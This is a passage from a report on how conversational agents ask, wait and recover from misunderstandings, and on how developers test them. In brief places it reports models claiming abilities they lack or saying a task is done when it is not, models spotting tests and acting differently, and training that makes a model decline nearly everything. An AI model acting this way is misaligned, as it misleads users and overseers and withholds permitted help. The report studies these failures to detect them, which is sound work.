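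| Condensing the conversation | Long, cluttered conversations | Extra model calls in the background | No |
| Training the model to wait | Answering too early | Retraining the model | No |
| Guided recovery | Misunderstandings that have already happened | An extra model call to check for errors | No |

### Stating the scope

The easiest method is to tell users what the agent is for. In TechTarget's *Tackling the 'ask me anything' challenge of a conversational interface*, two IBM researchers, Raphael Arar and Bob Moore, advise designers to have the agent state its scope in the first turn, for example by saying it can help book flights. Users who know this are less likely to ask about film times and will understand the refusal if they do. Bob Moore (not the Moore cited for the habitability gap) thinks inviting people to "ask me anything" makes the problem worse.

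The two also want users to learn six moves that work at any point in a conversation: asking what the agent can do, having it repeat itself, having it explain what it meant, closing a topic ("OK, thanks"), abandoning one ("Never mind"), and saying goodbye. Most of these are forms of repair, and people already use them with each other.

The advice to state an agent's scope comes from experienced designers, not from measurements. Kim and colleagues' hotel study gives it some indirect support, because people who weren't told GALAXY's limits didn't seem to work them out over five conversations. But a short statement of scope mainly prevents requests that are far from what the agent does. A user who reads "I can help you find restaurants" still doesn't know whether the agent has information on which restaurants allow dogs, and many unsupported requests are of this kind.

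A general-purpose assistant's scope is too broad to describe in one sentence, and Moore concedes that Alexa is a hard case. Asking the assistant "What can you do?" helps users only if the answer is true, and a language model's answer sometimes includes abilities it lacks. Developers can reduce that risk by writing the answer themselves or using ordinary code to generate it from the list of tools.

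### Suggested replies

Buttons with suggested replies give users more guidance. If someone presses "comedy", the agent doesn't have to interpret anything. *Analyzing and Simulating User Utterance Reformulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Wang and Balog, 2022) studied conversations between 150 people and five agents, 30 people per agent. Three agents recommended films, one recommended music and one helped with travel. Participants had to keep talking until they got a recommendation they liked, rephrasing if the agent didn't understand.

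Zhang and colleagues observed that people reworded their requests less often with agents that offered buttons, but they mention this in a single line and give no figure. Their closest comparison is between two film agents with similar functions, only one of which had buttons. The two agents also ran on different software, so the buttons may not account for the whole difference.

In the study, about 62% of rewordings came after the agent had failed to understand. Participants often rephrased the request and then, if that failed too, simplified it (80 times). The reverse order was also fairly common (53 times). Because participants were instructed to persist, the study can't show how many would normally have given up.

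When users simplify a message that the agent didn't understand, they can remove information it needs. One person asked for a taxi from the airport, was told that the agent didn't understand, and tried again with "A cab." The second message is easier to recognise, but it leaves out the airport. If the agent had replied "I can book a taxi, but where from?", the user would have known which part it had understood and would have had less reason to leave out the rest.

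Buttons also limit users to the options that the developer or the model supplied. Someone who wants something else may settle for the nearest option, and the developer then never learns what that person wanted. Users who found SlugBot too controlling might feel the same about an agent that offered only buttons, and buttons don't work on a speaker without a screen. Keeping a text box next to the buttons avoids most of these problems, as long as the agent can handle what people type there.

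### When to ask and when to act

If an agent isn't sure what the user means, it can ask for clarification or act on its best guess. A simple rule weighs the two costs. Let p be the chance that the agent's interpretation is right. If the agent acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so it should ask when:

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of asking

Suppose p is 0.85 and asking a question causes the user a loss of 2 units in time and annoyance. If the request is for a payment and sending it to the wrong person would cause a loss of 100, the expected loss from acting is 0.15 × 100 = 15. That is more than 2, so the agent should ask. If the request is for a song and playing the wrong one would cause a loss of 3, the expected loss is only 0.45, so the agent should play it without asking.

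With these costs, the agent should ask about the payment unless it is at least 98% sure, but ask about the song only if its best guess has less than a one-in-three chance of being right. The confidence threshold should therefore depend on the kind of request.

Developers can also reduce the harm that errors cause. If the app holds each payment for a minute and lets the user cancel it, the agent can ask fewer questions without doing more harm overall.

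The rule assumes that the user's answer will resolve the uncertainty. *Value of Information* (2026) sets out a more general version. For each question it might ask, the agent calculates how much the answer would improve its decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it. Otherwise, it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison, with a language model proposing the questions.

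On this account, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. If someone wants a reminder to call their mother, asking what the call is about would reduce the agent's uncertainty but would not change the reminder.

People seem to roughly follow this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people imagine situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants tended to recite the list when it was short, and were more likely to ask what the customer would like when it was long and they couldn't guess.

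In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask a question or to act after an instruction. Some possible mistakes were trivial, like opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when the instruction had two possible meanings instead of one, but a third meaning made no further difference. They rose by only about 4 points when the possible mistake was more serious. The participants were rating imaginary situations, in which asking a question took no effort.

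### Why the chance of being right is hard to estimate

The arithmetic is easy once the agent has a value for p, but a language model doesn't provide a reliable one. With many commercial models, developers can't see the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A developer can instead estimate p by asking the model how sure it is, or by running it several times and counting how often it gives the same interpretation.

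*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) shows how the second approach can fail. The system it describes decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. A model that interprets an instruction ten times often gives the same answer each time. Taken literally, this means that p is 1 and the agent never needs to ask, but all ten answers can be wrong. If the developer corrects for this by treating every unanimous vote as, say, 80% certain, all unanimous votes look equally doubtful. In two of the six set-ups Derner tested, a system that relied on votes alone never carried out a clear instruction.

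CATWAY therefore combines the vote with the model's separate scores for how ambiguous, impossible or risky the instruction seems. A statistical formula, fitted to household instructions with known answers, turns the vote and scores into probabilities. These are meant to be calibrated, so that when the agent gives a probability of 85%, it is right about 85% of the time.

The developer also fills in a table of penalties. In Derner's main example, the penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous one, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. These penalties determine the thresholds. If an instruction is either clear or ambiguous, the robot acts only when the chance that it is clear exceeds 5 in 6. If it is either clear or unsafe, the chance must exceed 18 in 19. In that case, the robot refuses without asking if the chance is below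 2 in 5.

On household instructions, CATWAY's average penalty per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives in the main comparison. One of those alternatives just told the model the penalty for each error. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests.

CATWAY's advantage shrank when Derner applied the same formula to new settings. It did significantly better in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 with two other kinds of robot and 10 of 18 on an external smart-home test. It was never significantly worse. Developers may therefore need to check estimates of p that work for one kind of request before relying on them for another.

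In the tests, three small models made decisions about written instructions, and no robot moved. CATWAY also needs eleven model runs per decision instead of one, which is a lot for a voice assistant that has a second or two to respond.

### How well models choose when to ask

By default, models differ widely in how often they ask questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models workplace tasks with some information missing, and a tool for asking a simulated user about it. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

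Gulati and colleagues' claim that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions is hard to accept on their evidence, because every task had something missing, although an agent could succeed at some of them anyway. Their evidence about timing is stronger. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, respectively.

To see whether that was too late, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they gave agents the missing information at fixed points. Sometimes this was the goal, meaning what the user wanted the agent to produce, and sometimes it was an input, such as which data to use. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed in at least one of three tries, on a set of fairly short tasks with software tools:

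| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal early does almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Most of that benefit is gone by the halfway point, when Claude typically asked its first question. The benefit of learning missing inputs declines more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some of them on their own. Some groups were small, so the finer differences may be due to chance, but the benefit of learning the goal drops by a large amount between 10% and 30% of the way through the task. On long tasks, an agent should probably find out what the user wants before it starts work.

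Other research mostly finds that models ask too few clarifying questions. AgentAbstain, a paper by Liu and colleagues, cites a test in which ten models asked for clarification less than they should have, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. It cites another in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

Making models ask more questions doesn't make them ask better ones. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether agents would ask about a user's standing rules, which they would need for later tasks. By default, the agents completed 15% to 24% of the later tasks that depended on such a rule, compared with 83% to 97% when they were told the rule.

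Most of the eight models rarely asked about rules. When required to ask every time, most models uncovered a rule they would need with only 6% to 10% of their questions. Four models that had asked by choice did better, at 10% to 22%. An instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" may therefore just produce more questions, each of which takes the user some effort to answer.

### Training assistants to collaborate

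Developers can also train a model on whole conversations, so that it learns which questions and suggestions help later in the conversation. This is one of the few methods that researchers have tried on real people. In *CollabLLM* (2025), 201 people wrote documents with one of three assistants: an ordinary model (Llama 3.1 8B), a more proactive version of it, or CollabLLM, which was trained this way. CollabLLM users spent 10.4% less time than those with the ordinary model and 15.6% less than those with the proactive one. About 64% found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 43% for the ordinary model.

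The proactive version seems to have slowed people down, which fits the finding that asking more questions doesn't necessarily mean asking better ones. CollabLLM shows that training can improve on the proactive version, at least for writing with a small model. But the writing task has no single correct document to compare the results with, so this doesn't show that CollabLLM would interpret a request for a reminder or a payment more accurately.

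Training of this kind usually relies on simulated users, and the choice of simulator matters. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people compared three assistants on their own writing tasks. They tended to prefer the assistant trained with a simulator that had been trained to imitate users. The assistant trained with a different kind of simulator did about as well as the one without this training.

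### Restating the request

Liu and colleagues attribute the trouble with split requests to misjudged intent, so they built a mediator, a second language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant then answers the rewritten request without seeing the original conversation, so its own earlier mistakes can't mislead it.

The mediator follows a short list of rules. Another model writes them by comparing failed conversations with successful ones in which the same request was stated in full, and working out what went wrong. One rule is to assume that users are dissatisfied with the last answer unless they explicitly approved it. Another is to collect details only from the user's messages, not the assistant's.

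In tests on four tasks with simulated users, the mediator raised the average score of GPT-4o-mini from 53.6% to 73.9% and that of DeepSeek V3.2, a reasoning model, from 60.8% to 81.9%. It recovered about three-fifths of the points these two models had lost when the request was split up, and a little over half of those GPT-5.2 had lost. The gains were largest on tool calls, where all three models improved by at least 40 points. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only about one point, so the rules seem to matter.

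RECAP and SNOWBALL also gather the user's details, but they keep the whole conversation in the model's context. The mediator's larger gains suggest that removing the old conversation helps, although the two studies used different set-ups. For example, only Liu and colleagues put the details in a natural order.

The rules may work better in these tests than in real conversations. The simulated users all behave in much the same way, and the mediator learned its rules from conversations with them. Ignoring the assistant's words works when users only add facts about a maths problem, but it would fail if the assistant offered three restaurants and the user replied "the second one". Liu and colleagues present the mediator as a way to adapt to each person's habits, but they haven't tested this with real people.

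A mediator also adds a model call and a delay to each turn, and if it restates the request wrongly, the user won't see the mistake. Before an important action, the agent could show the user the restated request as a clarification question.

### Condensing the conversation

In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) shorten cluttered conversations. After every four exchanges, a language model called the condenser rewrites them in the background as a single short exchange, which replaces the originals in what the agent reads. The latest exchange stays unchanged. The condenser works from examples that show when to keep the user's exact words, when to merge details and when to drop irrelevant turns.

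Condensing can lose something important, so a simple program called the decider checks each stretch of conversation first. If the user has written a lot and the agent's replies keep returning to the same material, the decider does not condense that stretch.

Singh and colleagues tested this on 752 conversations from ten collections. These are some of the results with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent:

| Task | Score with full history | Score with MT-OSC | Reduction in history |
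|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 83.5% | 84.8% | 72% |
| Tool calls | 81.1% | 86.8% | 25% |
| Python functions | 74.7% | 77.3% | 50% |
| Database queries | 77.0% | 79.4% | 1% |
| Recalling earlier turns | 94.2% | 92.2% | 55% |

The reduction in length is statistically significant, but the change in scores across the ten collections is not. It is best not to read much into the small gains, because the database score rose by more than two points even though almost nothing had been condensed.

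The model also had less room to improve in the MT-OSC tests, where it scored 77% before any condensing. In Laban and colleagues' tests, the same model scored only about 35% on database queries that arrived in pieces. MT-OSC may therefore do less for the worst multi-turn failures than is implied by its full title, which presents it as a path for models that get lost in conversation.

The method looks more useful when a conversation contains distractions. Inserting off-topic turns lowered the ordinary agents' scores by about 8%, and MT-OSC recovered up to 7 points. Shorter histories also take less computation to process and should bring quicker replies. Singh and colleagues estimate a saving of just over a second for a long history, based on other people's measurements. They tested 13 models as agents, but all the conversations came from existing collections or edited versions of them, so it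 is unknown whether users would notice a lost detail.

### Training a model to wait

Ordinary training may encourage models to answer too early, because a model rewarded only for correct answers loses nothing by guessing. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, therefore added a reward for withholding an answer. Their method, RLAAR, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

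One method trains a model on maths and programming problems that arrive in pieces. In about nine conversations out of ten, the model gets every piece and earns a reward for solving the problem. In the rest, the conversation stops early with some pieces missing, and the model earns a reward only for saying that it can't answer. Training starts with whole problems, then splits them into two pieces and eventually five, moving on each time the model's average reward reaches 80% of its initial level.

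In the best-known result, Qwen3 8B kept 75.1% of its single-message accuracy when requests arrived in pieces, up from 62.6%. Its average accuracy on these requests rose from about 51% to 61%. It gained 17 points on database queries and 4 on tool calls, neither of which was part of this training, so some of what it learned carried over to other tasks.

The trained model also became much better at recognising when it couldn't yet answer. When information was missing, it said so 73.4% of the time, up from 33.5%. Training Qwen3 8B to imitate a stronger model's conversations didn't have the same effect, and the share of accuracy it kept was almost unchanged, at 62.7%.

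The results are sensitive to the balance between the two rewards. With a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, RLAAR normally raised the share of accuracy kept from 58.8% to 71.9%. When half of the practice conversations rewarded holding back, the share fell to 27.4% because the model learned to decline nearly everything. Models trained to refuse unsupported requests can also learn to refuse too often.

RLAAR trains a model to decline by rewarding it for producing the word "Abstain", but a useful assistant would also have to tell the user which detail is missing. RLAAR's users were simulated, and its largest model had eight billion parameters. The method also requires retraining the model, which most developers who build on a commercial one can't do.

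### Recovering after a mistake

Even an agent that asks and waits well will sometimes misunderstand. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested a repair method called ReIn (Reasoning Inception), meant for companies that don't want to retrain their agent or change its carefully tested instructions. A second model reads the conversation and looks for known types of problems, such as an unclear "that one" or a request for an unsupported service. If it finds one, it writes a short diagnosis and a recovery plan, which the software inserts into the agent's reasoning before the agent replies.

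The researchers adapted airline and shopping tasks from a customer-service benchmark, with a language model playing the customer. Each conversation opened with a mistake. In one example, a customer asks to upgrade a flight, the agent assumes they mean business class, and the customer replies only "That's not what I meant." The agent then had to work out what had gone wrong. If the request was ambiguous, it had to file an internal report and then do what the customer wanted, and if the request was unsupported, it had to transfer the customer to a person.

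ReIn improved success with every combination of models tested. It also did better than adding the same advice to the agent's instructions or having the agent review its own draft. Without ReIn, the agents succeeded in almost none of the ambiguous cases and about 20% of the unsupported ones.

The near-zero figure understates how well the agents did, because success required filing a report that their ordinary instructions didn't mention. An agent that apologised, asked the right question and changed the booking correctly would still have failed without filing the report. ReIn prompted the agent to file it, so part of the improvement comes from the added reports rather than from better repair.

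Even with ReIn, Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded on only 18.5%, 25.9% and 25.9% of ambiguous airline requests in three repeated runs. That model is now old, and a current one might recover more often, with or without ReIn.

ReIn also depended on giving the agent a specific tool to use. When the recovery plan was only to begin the reply with "Sorry for the inconvenience", the agent ignored it every time and followed its original instructions. A company that wants an agent to recover in a certain way may therefore have to build a tool for it.

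Kim and colleagues also let ReIn check every turn of the airline conversations, and success improved further in most situations. But all these conversations had started with a mistake, so the test shows little about how often ReIn would interrupt a conversation that was going well.

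## How can developers test for language they did not think of?

Before release, developers can test an agent with messages they write or generate. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they cover only the kinds of language the developers thought to include. Developers have to study what real users say to find the rest.

### Turning requirements into automatic tests

Emely is a chatbot that helps newcomers to Sweden practise Swedish in mock job interviews. *Quality Assurance of Generative Dialog Models in an Evolving Conversational Agent* (Borg, Hagelborn and colleagues, 2022) presents 37 requirements for Emely's language model and automatic tests for 15 of them. About half of those 15 requirements concern the different ways users might phrase things.

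The researchers had a second chatbot, Blenderbot, keep up a conversation with Emely's model. At random points, they replaced one of Blenderbot's messages with a fact about the user, such as "I studied at Shiraz University", and a later message with a question about that fact. The model passed if its answer matched the fact. Other tests used the same method but varied the question:

| Requirement | How the test varied the question |
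|---|---|
| Remember what the user said | No change, but other messages came in between |
| Understand a question put in different ways | Picked one of several hand-written versions |
| Understand a question that leaves something unsaid | Gave the context in one sentence and asked in the next |
| Cope with typing mistakes | Inserted random errors |
| Cope with the wrong word order | Swapped words at random |
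| Cope with missing words | Dropped words at random |

Emely's model mostly failed the plain memory test. The researchers ran 200 conversations with each of three versions, and 173 to 181 of each 200 included at least one failure. They therefore left out the results for the varied questions. If a model usually can't answer "Where did I study?", its failure on "Where I study?" doesn't show how it handles missing words.

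The team reported results for six of the 15 requirements, and some of the tests helped compare versions. With version 0.2, 192 of 200 conversations contained replies that repeated themselves, including one with 64 z's in a row. Version 0.4 reduced this to 20 conversations, but the model repeated earlier questions 1,159 times, up from 670.

Some test results were also wrong. When Borg and colleagues checked 100 memory results by hand, they found 11 passes that should have been failures. For example, the program treated anything other than a clear no as a yes, so if the model replied "What do you mean by that?" to the question "Am I good at working with people?", the reply counted as a yes.

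A more basic limitation is that the tests covered only the language model, which works in English. Emely first transcribes the user's speech and translates it from Swedish. These steps may remove a learner's mistake or change it into a different one, so dropping random English words imitates such mistakes poorly.

### Keeping or changing the meaning

A memory test needs a known right answer. When testers don't have one, they can compare the agent's responses to two related messages, which software testers call metamorphic testing. The agent should take the same action if both messages mean the same thing, and usually a different action if they don't.

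*Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) describes two opposite faults that such tests can reveal. An over-sensitive model changes its response even though the meaning is the same, for instance when two words are swapped. An over-stable model gives the same response even though the meaning is different, for instance when "install Ubuntu" becomes "uninstall Ubuntu".

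The researchers tested two models trained on technical support chats and found both faults. They scored each reply by how well its technical terms matched those in the original human reply. For technical verbs, one model scored 5.9 out of 100 on the original messages and 4.3 on paraphrases. Adding "not" to the messages should have lowered the score, because the original reply no longer fitted, but the model scored 6.1.

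Those scores are so low that they are weak evidence on their own. But adding "not" changed the model's replies only about as much as swapping neighbouring words did, which suggests that the model treated a reversal of meaning like a small mistake in word order.

A third system was even more over-stable. In it, two bots talked to each other to find the one item that was on both of their lists. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word except the names of things with random words, the bots still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 94% normally. A developer who tested only paraphrases could have concluded that this system was extremely robust.

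*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents *CheckList*, a testing method that combines both kinds of comparison with simple tests that have a known answer. Developers list the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation, names or typos, and write all three kinds of test for each ability where they can. They can turn one idea into hundreds of test sentences by swapping words in a template.

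The researchers tried this on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed at least 90% of the tests with sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a separate study, practitioners who used the method wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. These services are old and aren't dialogue agents, but the second study suggests that a list of abilities helps people think of cases they would otherwise miss.

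### False alarms and shared mistakes

Comparing responses lets developers run many tests, but many of the apparent failures aren't real. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 561,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models. The expected relation between responses didn't hold in 18% of the tests. The researchers read more than 900 of these cases and found that only 62% were real errors.

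False alarms most often occurred because the change to the message had altered its meaning too much or too little. In one test, a program misspelt "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, so a different answer was hardly a fault in the model.

This kind of test also misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. In about 27% of the tests, the model got the original question wrong but still passed, often because it made a similar mistake on the altered one. Even a real failure can be hard to fix because, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out, developers can trace a failed test of ordinary software to a particular piece of code, while the cause of a model's failure may lie somewhere among its billions of parameters.

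### Testing agents that take actions

An agent's actions are easier to compare than its sentences. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the functions an agent can call. For each detail a function needs, it lists kinds of valid, invalid and missing values, and a language model writes a plain request for each kind. The model then rewords each request in ways that might cause errors, such as having the user hesitate between two options. A separate check discards rewordings that change the request's meaning.

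One example is an agent that controls a smart lock. When a user asked it to let a guest in every week, which the lock didn't support, the agent gave the guest permanent access. When another user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving a time, it gave the guest access for the whole day instead of asking for a time. An existing collection had four tests for the guest-access function, but none of them used an invalid value.

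Feng and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a smart-home agent and found at least one error in 72% of the kinds of valid request and 63% of the kinds with missing details. Their method searches for difficult wordings and gets several attempts at each kind of request, so these percentages don't measure how often the agent fails.

*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need a list of functions. A language model first talks to a customer-service agent and collects the rules the agent mentions, such as that all flights in a booking must be in the same cabin class. The same model then writes tests of these rules, along with versions altered according to instructions such as "omit one required input". Of 1,176 tests on four agents, 12 exposed a fault that a human expert confirmed. Ten of those 12 were altered tests, although altered tests made up only about half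 of the total.

The method has two weaknesses. It tested fewer than a quarter of the rules with both a request the agent should refuse and one it should accept. If the only test of a cabin-change rule is a request the agent should refuse, an agent that refuses every cabin change will pass. The method also gets the expected results from the agent's own statements, so if the agent consistently gets a rule wrong, the mistake may become the expected result.

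### A small test suite for one reminder

*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) combines seven changes that keep the meaning with one that alters it. A developer can do something similar for a single reminder. In this example, it is two in the afternoon, the user has no reminders yet, and the agent can set reminders only for fixed times:

| Message | Expected result |
|---|---|
| "Remind me to call Mum at six this evening." | One reminder to call Mum at 18:00 |
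| "Don't let me forget to ring my mother at six tonight." | The same |
| "remnd me cal mum 6pm" | The same |
| "Remind me to call Mum at six this evening. Should I make it seven? No, leave it." | The same |
| "Remind me to call Mum at seven this evening." | One reminder at 19:00 |
| "Remind me to call Mum at six this evening. Actually, make it half past seven." | One reminder at 19:30 and none at 18:00 |
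| "Don't remind me to call Mum at six this evening." | No reminder |
| "Remind me to call Mum this evening." | A question about the time, and no reminder yet |
| "Remind me to call Mum as soon as she's off the phone to my sister." | An admission that it can't do this, and no reminder |

The test program should check the list of reminders as well as the reply, since an agent can say "Done" without having done anything. It should accept "ring Mum" as well as "call Mum" in the reminder's text. It should also send each message, including the original, several times, each time in a new conversation, to allow for chance variation.

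An agent that sets a reminder for six whatever the user says will pass the first four tests and fail the rest. An agent that never does anything will pass only the test that begins "Don't remind me".

Good results on a suite like this may not carry over to more open tasks. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when an agent has only a few possible actions, a reworded request will probably still lead to the right one. But if the agent has to research a question on the web, a slightly different reading can lead it to different sources, and the error can grow with each step.

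### What 300 tests without a failure can prove

Nine messages can't show how often the agent will fail in use. For that, the developer needs a random sample of real requests. If the agent fails on a share p of all requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 tests and a failure rate of 1%, that chance is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If an agent passes 300 tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1%, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. For an agent that receives a million requests a day, that still allows up to about 10,000 failures a day.

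The true number may be much lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n. To show that there are no more than 100 failures a day, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. One failure among the original 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the scoring catches every failure. If the 300 tests are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the agent always gets all ten wordings of a request right or all ten wrong, there are only 30 independent results and the limit rises to nearly 10%. If the tests are independent but the scoring misses half of the failures, the limit doubles from 1% to 2%.

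The most serious problem arises when the tests don't come from real use. Suppose 5% of real requests are hints and the agent fails on 40% of those, but the developer's tests contain no hints. The agent could pass all 300 tests and still fail on 2% of real requests, or 20,000 a day. Running 30,000 more tests of the same kind would lower the calculated limit without revealing these failures.

Even a random sample can miss rare kinds of language. If one request in 1,000 is in a particular dialect, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 will contain none. Developers who want to know how the agent treats those users have to deliberately collect more of their requests, then weight them by their actual share of all requests when calculating the overall rate.

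### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests realistic by reusing conversations that people have already had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes an older model's reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic checks then look for undesirable behaviour, such as lying about using tools.

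OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and predicted how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, the prediction would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a behaviour at that rate would still occur about five times a day.

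Another advantage of testing with real conversations is that models seem less likely to recognise them as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) argues that models can often recognise ordinary tests and may behave differently when they do. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but nearly all of the examples in some traditional test collections.

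The 20 kinds of behaviour were mostly misconduct, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the models misunderstood an ordinary request. The same method could measure that if the checks could recognise a misunderstanding. But the method replaces only one reply, so it can't show what the user would have said next. The old conversations also reflect what people thought the old model could do, and people may ask a better model for different things.

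Replaying is riskier with an agent that can act, because a replayed "text Anna" could send Anna a real message. For coding agents, OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original files and records of earlier tool calls, and its imitations were close enough that a model used to tell real runs from simulated ones did little better than chance.

### The cost to privacy

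Testing on real conversations means processing things people may have said in confidence. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only overall results. These precautions are sensible, but a message can reveal who wrote it without containing a name. For example, "Remind me to call Mum after her court hearing on Thursday" might identify the writer to someone who knows the family.

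Leaving out people who object also makes the sample less representative. Those people may be more likely to discuss their health or finances, so developers could underestimate the agent's failures on those subjects.

Outside researchers usually can't use these conversations. In a companion post, OpenAI tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the company's own recent data. Researchers can therefore use WildChat to spot large problems, but its predictions are too imprecise to measure small ones.

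### Releasing the agent in stages

Only real users can show how people will respond to the new agent, so developers can release it to a small group first. If a service gets a million requests a day and 1% of users get the new agent, the new agent handles about 10,000 requests a day. A 1% failure rate then causes about 100 failures a day instead of 10,000. Developers can fix the problem or go back to the old version before most people notice.

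The developer should choose this group at random and compare it with people who still have the old version. Beta volunteers are probably more patient and more interested in technology than most users. The first stage also has to last long enough for failures to appear, since a reminder set on Monday for Friday can't fail until Friday. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among 10,000 requests.

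### Looking for signs of trouble

Once people are using the agent, a program can flag conversations in which they repeat a request in different words, say "No, I meant the other one", or delete a reminder the agent has just set. These signs are useful but unreliable. "Remind me to call Dad" looks like a rewording of "Remind me to call Mum", but it is probably a second request. In Zhang and colleagues' study of recommendation agents, more than a third of rewordings didn't follow a failure to understand.

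An agent can work badly even if few users complain. Chirpy Cardinal's users complained immediately about only 15% of its errors, and GALAXY's users never complained about its pretending. Some errors annoy people far more than others, so developers can't estimate the total number of errors by multiplying complaints by seven. Complaints may even fall if a new version pretends more often and admits its limits less often.

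Developers need to review a random sample of conversations, including ones in which the user seemed satisfied. Flagged conversations are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but only a random sample can show how common failures are.

Some checks don't require anyone to read the conversation. If the agent says it has set a reminder, a program can look for that reminder in the user's list. This catches a false claim that the reminder was set, but it won't catch a reminder set for the wrong time unless the program is also given the time the user wanted.

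When developers find a failure, they can replace any private details and add it to the test suite to check whether later versions fail in the same way. Lin and colleagues checked how well their own tests would catch new faults by changing one rule at a time in an airline agent and a shopping agent. The tests caught all eight changes to the airline agent but only four of eight to the shopping agent. One missed change altered the reasons the shop accepts for cancelling an order.

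## Do simulated users predict how real people will fare?

Replaying an old conversation can't show how the user would have answered a new reply, so developers need someone to talk to the agent when they test whole conversations. Recruiting people for every test is expensive, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* that it also makes comparisons hard to repeat. Many developers therefore have a language model play the user, as in the tests of sharded conversations.

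Testing with simulated users works only if agents do about as well with them as with people. In the health trial, simulated patients did far better than real ones. There is more evidence from customer service, where researchers have given people and simulators the same tasks.

### How τ-bench works

Most of these tasks come from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), which has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each, a language model playing the customer receives private instructions. In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

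The agent can't see these instructions. It has tools for reading and changing the shop's records, and its rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. It therefore has to find out what Mei wants, work out that she can't have both, and tell her what each option would save.

When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state. Here the only change should be the bottle's return, and the agent's messages must include both 54.04 and 41.64. The researchers revised each customer's instructions until only one outcome was correct, so the course of the conversation doesn't affect the marking. But an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the rules and could still pass.

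The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so repeating a task also tests whether the agent is consistent. If an agent passes six of eight runs, two of those runs picked at random have a 54% chance (6/8 × 5/7) of both being passes. In the original tests, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run but only about 25% on all eight. Those scores are now dated, but researchers still use the benchmark and its successor, tau2-bench.

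### Putting people in the simulator's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The agent passed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

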